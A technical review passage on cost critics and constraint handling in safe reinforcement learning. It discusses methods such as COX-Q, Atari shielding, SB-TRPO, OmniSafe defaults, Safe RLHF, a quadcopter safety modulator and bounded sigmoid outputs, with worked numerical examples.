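Off-policy agents can also break rules because they explore without regard to cost. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, shifts each action in a direction that raises an optimistic estimate of reward before the agent executes it. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q allows only shifts that should neither lower reward nor raise cost. If the predicted cost is under the limit, the shift stops where it would reach the limit.

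Suppose the budget is 1.0, the predicted cost is 0.8 and each unit of shift raises that cost by 0.5. COX-Q then allows a shift of 0.4. If the true cost was already 1.0, this shift raises it to 1.2, which is over budget. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the control fails while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training. As a second safeguard, COX-Q limits the size of the shift based on recently measured costs. According to the text, this limit tightens when the agent exceeds the budget, but the printed formula would loosen it, so the sign is probably a misprint.

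COX-Q estimates cost with five critics, each of which predicts 25 or 32 quantiles of the cost distribution rather than a single average. It pools these predictions and can drop the lowest before using the rest as a training target. For example, pooled predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 1.5, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 2.0. Because this increase is part of the training target, it can accumulate through bootstrapping, unlike the addition in CAL.

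The paper's list of settings shows that Li and colleagues dropped the lowest predictions of cost only for the running robots. They measured the critics' bias on the navigation tasks, where dropping too many predictions could have suppressed learning. On those tasks, they kept every prediction and updated the policy and λ using an upper estimate of the average over the worse half of outcomes. COX-Q's near-zero bias is therefore evidence for pooling the critics, but it doesn't show whether dropping the lowest predictions makes estimates more accurate.

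COX-Q performed well on four running robots and five navigation tasks, with ten runs per method. On navigation, its reward matched or exceeded that of the off-policy competitors, with the clearest lead on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1, and its costs eventually fell below the limit of 10. The exploration rule contributed little on these tasks, where reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of cases during the first 200,000 steps. The rule made more difference for the running robots, where it kept costs during training near or below the budget. The main text gives that budget as 5 and the appendix as 25, so it is hard to say how strict the test was.

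Li and colleagues then tested the methods in simulated driving, with one training run per method and 2,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Each cell below gives collisions in testing, then collisions and departures from the road during training.

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 1,570 | 186 / 1,544 | 99 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 33 / 1,755 | 23 / 739 | 12 / 1,123 |
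| T-junction | 55 / 1,965 | 36 / 1,675 | 21 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions of the three, but more unsafe events than CAL during training in every scenario. On these figures, COX-Q would be the better choice for training in a simulator, but perhaps not on a road. All three agents far exceeded the nominal limit of two collisions in 2,000 episodes. With a single training run, part of any difference may be luck.

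### The larger or the smaller of two predictions

A correction that takes less compute uses only two critics. TD3 and SAC train on the smaller of two reward predictions to limit overestimation. The equivalent for cost is to train on the larger prediction, which limits underestimation. Training on the smaller cost prediction limits overestimation instead.

Both choices are special cases of Wu and colleagues' formula. If two critics predict 4 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2. The larger prediction is the mean plus one standard deviation, or k = 1, and the smaller one corresponds to k = −1.

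The better choice depends on how strongly the policy selects for low cost. The ten-action example shows this if each critic makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate used for each action | Average error if the policy ignores cost | Average error if it picks the lowest of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0 | −1.54 |
| Mean of two critics | 0 | −1.09 |
| Larger of two | +0.56 | −0.67 |
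| Smaller of two | −0.56 | −1.87 |

When λ is large, the policy resembles the one in the right-hand column, and even the larger prediction is too low. When λ is near zero, the larger prediction is too high. Because the multiplier λ rises and falls during training, no fixed choice of prediction suits the whole run. Gao and colleagues compared MICE with a cost critic modelled on TD3 and report that MICE's memory corrected underestimation more accurately, and that MICE achieved better compliance and more reward.

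In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) use the smaller cost prediction. They train one policy to maximise the score in a video game and a backup policy to minimise cost. A shield switches to the backup when the main policy seems likely to break a rule, for instance by letting its weapon overheat. They chose the smaller prediction because overestimating cost would make the shield interrupt safe play.

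Their main policy learns only from reward, so it does not favour actions whose costs are underestimated or overestimated. The usual argument for using the larger prediction therefore does not apply, and there is also no selection bias for the smaller prediction to cancel. In the table's left-hand column, using the smaller prediction replaces an unbiased estimate with one that is too low.

The shield makes this risk worse. Before each move, a learned model of the game generates 512 continuations of 15 steps each. The algorithm adds up the predicted cost of each continuation, then adds the smaller critic's prediction for its last state. A continuation counts as unsafe if this total reaches 97 per cent of the cost of one violation. The backup policy takes over if more than about 1 per cent of continuations are unsafe.

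The figure of 97 per cent is the discounted cost of a violation that is certain to happen about 30 steps ahead. But a critic predicts an average over outcomes. If none of the 15 generated steps contains a violation and the critics correctly predict an even chance of one soon afterwards, the total is only about 50 per cent and the continuation counts as safe. Even a certain violation can be missed when the critics disagree. If one predicts 98 per cent and the other 94, the continuation counts as safe because the smaller prediction is used, although the larger is above the threshold.

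Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on two games, with one run of 40 million frames for each agent.

| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 34,753 | 57,504 | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | 11,400 | 7,040 | 15,697 | 4,889 |

Violations fell by 27 per cent in Assault and 69 per cent in Seaquest, so the shield can help despite its lenient threshold. The experiment does not compare using the smaller prediction with using the larger one or a single critic. The shield still allowed thousands of violations, and a stricter estimate might have prevented some of them.

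### Estimating cost from complete episodes

On-policy methods can avoid bootstrapping errors by using the observed costs of complete episodes. The algorithm in *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026), designed for tasks in which no violation is acceptable, can do this.

Their algorithm computes one policy update that would improve reward most and another that would reduce cost most, then mixes them. The mixture must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost. Suppose the fraction is 0.75, the cost update would lower cost by 0.4, and the reward update would raise cost by 0.2. The mixture must then lower cost by 0.3, which takes five parts of the cost update to one part of the reward update. With a fraction of 1, the rule becomes Constrained Policy Optimization, which Kanwar and colleagues say tends to get stuck at policies that are safe but accomplish little.

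This rule has no multiplier λ and does not compare predictions with a positive budget. It needs the direction in which cost falls fastest, which is calculated from the cost advantages of the sampled actions. In principle, these advantages can come from either a critic or complete episodes. The theorem that a small enough update lowers cost applies to the true direction, so its practical usefulness depends on how accurately that direction is estimated.

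To see how much noise complete episodes add, suppose a policy breaks a rule with probability 0.025 at every step, independently of the other steps. The true discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is then again 2.5. A training target can use the observed costs for the first n steps and a critic's prediction for the rest.

| Observed steps in the target | Share of the critic's error that remains | Standard deviation of the target |
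|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.03 |
| Complete episode of 1,000 steps | almost 0% | 1.11 |

If the critic is 0.5 too low everywhere, a one-step target is also about 0.5 too low, however much data the agent collects. The average of five complete episodes has a standard error of 0.5, which shrinks with more episodes. Complete episodes are therefore better than a biased critic for measuring a policy's overall cost.

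Complete episodes are much less efficient than one-step targets for comparing actions. To detect a difference of 0.1 between two actions, the standard error of the comparison should be at most 0.1. This takes about 245 independent samples of each action with complete episodes, but only five with one-step targets and an accurate critic. Steps from the same episode share most of their later costs, so they do not count as independent samples.

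The noise is most troublesome once the policy is nearly safe. If the probability of a violation falls to one in 10,000 steps, a batch of 20,000 steps contains two violations on average and none about 14 per cent of the time. When a batch contains none, an estimate based only on observed costs is zero for every action. SB-TRPO then has no cost to reduce and applies the reward update alone, even if this leads the policy back towards a hazard from the previous batch. A critic can retain some information from earlier violations, unless later safe data have erased it.

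## What robot and language-model systems use

Researchers often use a safety critic from a software library, along with the regularisers built into it. In OmniSafe (2023), the code that trains a cost critic includes weight decay, labelled the critic norm, and gradient-norm clipping. Each can be switched on or off separately. The code has no output penalty or change clipping.

### Software defaults

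OmniSafe's documentation lists the settings for weight decay and gradient clipping without their default values. The experiments in *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral decision-making, used the library's PPO-Lagrangian with largely default settings. They applied weight decay with a coefficient of 0.001 and gradient clipping with a limit of 40, so these are probably the defaults.

A coefficient of 0.001 has little effect on predictions for common states, but in the earlier example of a critic that stores one number per state, it halved the prediction for a dangerous state that made up 0.1 per cent of the data. A neural network can avoid much of this loss by spreading a prediction over many weights. If ten hidden units respond to the dangerous state, the prediction is 91 per cent of the target instead of 50, ignoring the weights that lead into those units. OmniSafe also penalises the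 constant terms, which most implementations exempt, so even a prediction that is the same for every state carries a small penalty.

OmniSafe trains the cost critic with Adam, which could make the penalty much stronger because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Suppose a weight of 1 affects only the predictions near one hazard, and the agent stops going there. The weight's only gradient then comes from the penalty, and it is 0.002. With a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would take about 350,000 updates to halve the weight. With Adam, the influence of earlier, larger gradients fades over some thousands of updates, and the tiny gradient then produces nearly a full step. From that point, Adam halves the weight in roughly 700 updates, or little more than two passes through 20,000 steps of data in batches of 64.

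That is an extreme case, because most weights in a real network also affect predictions for safe states, and the gradients from those states would largely outweigh the penalty. But the penalty could still make a critic forget a hazard that the agent has learned to avoid. Researchers could check for this by recording the critic's predictions at a fixed set of dangerous states.

The gradient limit of 40 looks mild by comparison. OmniSafe's documentation describes a critic whose last hidden layer has 64 tanh units, each with an output between −1 and 1. If one example in a batch of 64 has an error of 50 and the rest have none, the gradient of the output layer has a length of at most 12.6. Earlier layers add to this, but a single surprising violation would often not trigger clipping. A limit of 0.5 would shrink a gradient of length 12.6 about 25-fold.

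Both limits are in use. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding, lists a limit of 0.5 for its tabular tasks and 40 for the Atari game Seaquest. It also uses a separate discount factor for cost, set to 0.95 on Seaquest. Like an output penalty, this shortens the critic's horizon, but here the horizon of 20 steps follows from an explicit setting.

Another library, FSRL, offers change clipping, but only when reward normalisation is on. This rule is sensible because the effect of a fixed limit depends strongly on the scale of the predictions.

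The checks on OmniSafe do not show whether its stabilisers, such as weight decay and clipping, help. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares its versions of reward-only algorithms with those in two established libraries. On a simulated ant task, its PPO had a return of 4,296, against 2,607 and 1,781 for the other libraries. On a running task, the return was 3,507, against 6,299 and 5,075. The libraries differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of weight decay or clipping, and it measures only reward.

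*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tuned OmniSafe's methods over three discount factors and three critic learning rates, and found that the defaults were generally best. This supports the defaults for those two settings only. An ablation of the other two should now be practical, because the simulator in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors. That speed let the researchers run ten seeds of 500 million steps for each method.

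### Cost models and cost critics

In language-model training, a cost model scores how harmful a finished answer is, and a cost critic predicts that score from the unfinished answer.

Dai and colleagues introduced both in *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a chatbot to be helpful while limiting harm. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below it.

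The critic is used to identify which part of an answer caused the harm. For example, it might predict a cost of −4 for the first sentences of an answer, then 3 once the text turns to instructions for stealing a car. The finished answer has a cost of 5. The algorithm attributes most of the harm to the words where the prediction jumped, and the update makes them less likely. Without a critic, the algorithm would have only the cost of the whole answer to work from.

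An error in the cost model is more serious than one in the critic. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful answer a score of −2, a perfect critic learns to predict −2, and no regulariser can correct the error. The cost model also affects the multiplier λ, which Safe RLHF updates from the average score of recent answers. The critic affects the policy only through the cost advantage, where an error of the same size everywhere cancels, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

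Safe RLHF's code uses change clipping for its critics, usually with a limit of 5, and has no output penalty. It also limits the reward and cost signals that the critics learn from to between −50 and 50, but this does not cap the critics' predictions.

With common settings, clipping the change in the critic's predictions has no effect. If the algorithm uses each batch of answers for a single update, the critic has not changed since its previous prediction, so there is no change to clip. Clipping matters only if the algorithm splits a batch into several updates or goes through it more than once. A list of settings can therefore include a stabiliser that never affected the results.

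Costs can be negative here, so SMPO's output penalty, which pulls predictions towards zero, would lower the predicted cost of harmful answers and raise that of safe ones. The critic would distinguish less clearly between the two, without becoming cautious or optimistic overall. A floor at zero, which helps a robot's cost critic, would be worse, because all safe answers would look equally safe.

The loss of contrast also depends on how the critic's targets are built. Safe RLHF does not discount, and a typical answer has hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). With β = 0.1 and one-step bootstrapping, a critic 50 tokens from the end would predict less than 1 per cent of the final score. Safe RLHF instead averages the predictions at later tokens with the final score, giving each successive prediction 5 per cent of the remaining weight. With the same penalty, the critic would then predict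 72 per cent of the score at 50 tokens from the end, and 9 per cent at 500. Targets that rely more on observed outcomes therefore avoid most of the compounding, but not over long answers.

Dai and colleagues tested the whole method by training Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, in three rounds. Human evaluators found that the share of harmful answers fell from about 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The researchers also introduced new data and new cost models between rounds, so the fall is weak evidence about the critics. In ablations, they replaced the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights and changed the design of the cost model. These parts probably matter more than the critic's clip, which can have little effect.

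Later work has mostly added caution somewhere other than the cost estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit. The finished model is then accepted only if a test shows that an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the actual limit. This resembles the methods that raise cost estimates, but the extra caution never enters a bootstrapped target, so it cannot accumulate.

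Some training methods have no critic. GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. A constrained version needs a cost model but no cost critic, so critic regularisation doesn't apply to it. In its basic form, however, it penalises every token in a harmful answer equally, including those in harmless opening sentences.

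### A hovering drone

Wu and colleagues used a safety critic outside simulation in their advertising trial, while Ju and colleagues used their quadruped critic only in simulation. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a safety critic on a real robot, a 28-gram quadcopter called the Crazyflie 2.1. It had to hover at a height of 1.5 metres without tilting or turning too far.

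Despite the similar name, their method does not reweight rewards as SMPO does. One policy proposes an action for reward alone. A second network, the modulator, adds a correction, and it learns to minimise

½‖correction‖² + λ Q_C

where Q_C is the predicted cost of the corrected action. If an extra unit of correction lowers predicted cost at a rate of 2 and λ is 0.1, the best correction is 0.2. The modulator follows the critic's slope, so adding the same amount to every prediction would change nothing. λ comes from the measured costs of whole episodes.

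A second critic and delayed target networks stabilise the cost critic. The paper mentions no penalty or cap on its output, and all the networks have linear outputs, so predicted cost can fall below zero. The printed training loss uses the highest predicted cost over next actions, which would make the critic pessimistic. The gradient printed below it has no such maximum, so it is unclear which version the drone used.

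Most of the paper's theory concerns overestimated reward. The reward critic predicts a mean and a standard deviation σ, and Qi and colleagues keep σ at or above a chosen minimum of at least 1. Each update to the mean is divided by σ², which they conclude reduces overestimation. With σ = 2, an update carries only a quarter of the bias but also only a quarter of every correction, as with a lower learning rate. The critic therefore settles at the same value for a given target. In simulation, its estimates were less inflated than those of ordinary SAC, but the method also uses the smaller of two reward predictions, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of dividing by σ².

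Qi and colleagues leave the cost critic out of this scheme because the budget is fixed. That is a weak reason, since costs still vary between episodes.

They trained in simulation for five million steps, then flew the drone and counted violations with a motion-capture system. A violation occurred when an angle left its permitted range of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) on either side of zero. The printed formula assigns a cost to angles inside the range, which must be a misprint. The table gives the average counts over five rounds of flight.

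| Controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained without regard to cost | 72.8 | 74.4 | 95.0 | 242.2 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 20.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 | 47.8 |

Total violations fell by 80 per cent on the machine itself. They ended just under the budget of 50, with a reported spread of 4.4, so some rounds may have exceeded the budget. The budget is ambiguous because the formula for λ compares it with a discounted sum, while the reported results treat it as a plain count. Under the formula, with γ = 0.99, a policy could spread about 500 violations over a 1,000-step episode before λ began to rise.

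The flight results are good evidence that the complete system transfers to hardware, but the only other controller in the table had no safety training, and a much simpler safety method might also have beaten it. Because all the learning took place in simulation, the counts don't measure how many violations the drone would commit while learning.

Lagrangian SAC, the natural method to compare against, had already failed in simulation. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of trading reward against cost in one policy. The cost critic's predictions may instead have diverged, a problem that Simsir and colleagues stopped with a floor at zero. A plot of predicted cost would show which explanation is right.

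### Output layers with built-in bounds

A network can also have a last layer that makes impossible predictions impossible to express. The usual choice for a probability is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any raw output z into a number between 0 and 1. (From here on, σ stands for this function.)

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use a variant, the sigmoid raised to a power k. Their agent moves through a simulated city by choosing options, which are manoeuvres of many steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic predicts the probability that a whole option will be safe, so a high value is good. Its training target is

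P(safe now) × [b + (1 − b) × predicted safety of the rest]

where b is the probability that the option ends at the next state. Every part of this lies between 0 and 1, so the target does too. A critic that stores its predictions in a table therefore stays in range without any clip, and the power sigmoid does the same for a neural network.

The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's predicted safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their predicted safety is 0.1 and 0.9, the new probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. Only the ratio of the safety predictions matters, so halving both would not change the new probabilities.

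Ascari and colleagues raised the sigmoid to a power k because the probability that a long option is safe can be very small. Expressing a probability of one in a million takes a raw output of −13.8 with an ordinary sigmoid, but only −3.4 with the fourth power. They set k to 4 on a large map and 2 on a smaller one where the agent sometimes repeats its previous move by accident. The benefit may be slight in these experiments, because the sensors are free of noise and the large map has no such accidents, so the true probability that an option there is safe is either 1 or 0.

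Raising the sigmoid to the fourth power also lowers the critic's initial predictions. With a raw output of zero, an ordinary sigmoid gives 0.5 and its fourth power gives 0.06, so an untrained critic predicts that nearly everything is dangerous. This doesn't affect the shield at first, because the shield uses ratios, but a method that compared the prediction with a fixed threshold might block every option.

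Bounding the output this way avoids the stuck predictions that clipping can cause, because a sigmoid's gradient never reaches exactly zero, though it can become very small. If the critic gives an option a 99 per cent chance of being safe and the option fails, the squared error gives a gradient about 13 times weaker than if the critic had predicted 50 per cent. Raising the sigmoid to a power hardly changes this. For an ordinary sigmoid, the standard remedy is to train on cross-entropy, a loss whose gradient is the prediction minus the target.

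In simulations with ten seeds per method, the agent that trained its critic as it learned had 83 per cent fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent on the large map and 80 per cent fewer on the smaller one. A critic trained beforehand nearly eliminated violations, though some may have occurred while its training data was being collected. Ascari and colleagues did not vary k, so the reductions can only be attributed to the shield as a whole.

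A cost critic could use the same layer, multiplied by 100 to cover its full range when γ = 0.99. The power would then have the opposite effect on caution, because a low prediction from this critic means safety. An untrained critic with an ordinary sigmoid would predict a cost of 50, far above the 2.5 of a policy that just meets a budget of 25. With k = 5, the initial prediction would be 3.1. An ordinary sigmoid would start at 2.4 if the last layer's constant term were initially set to −3.7.
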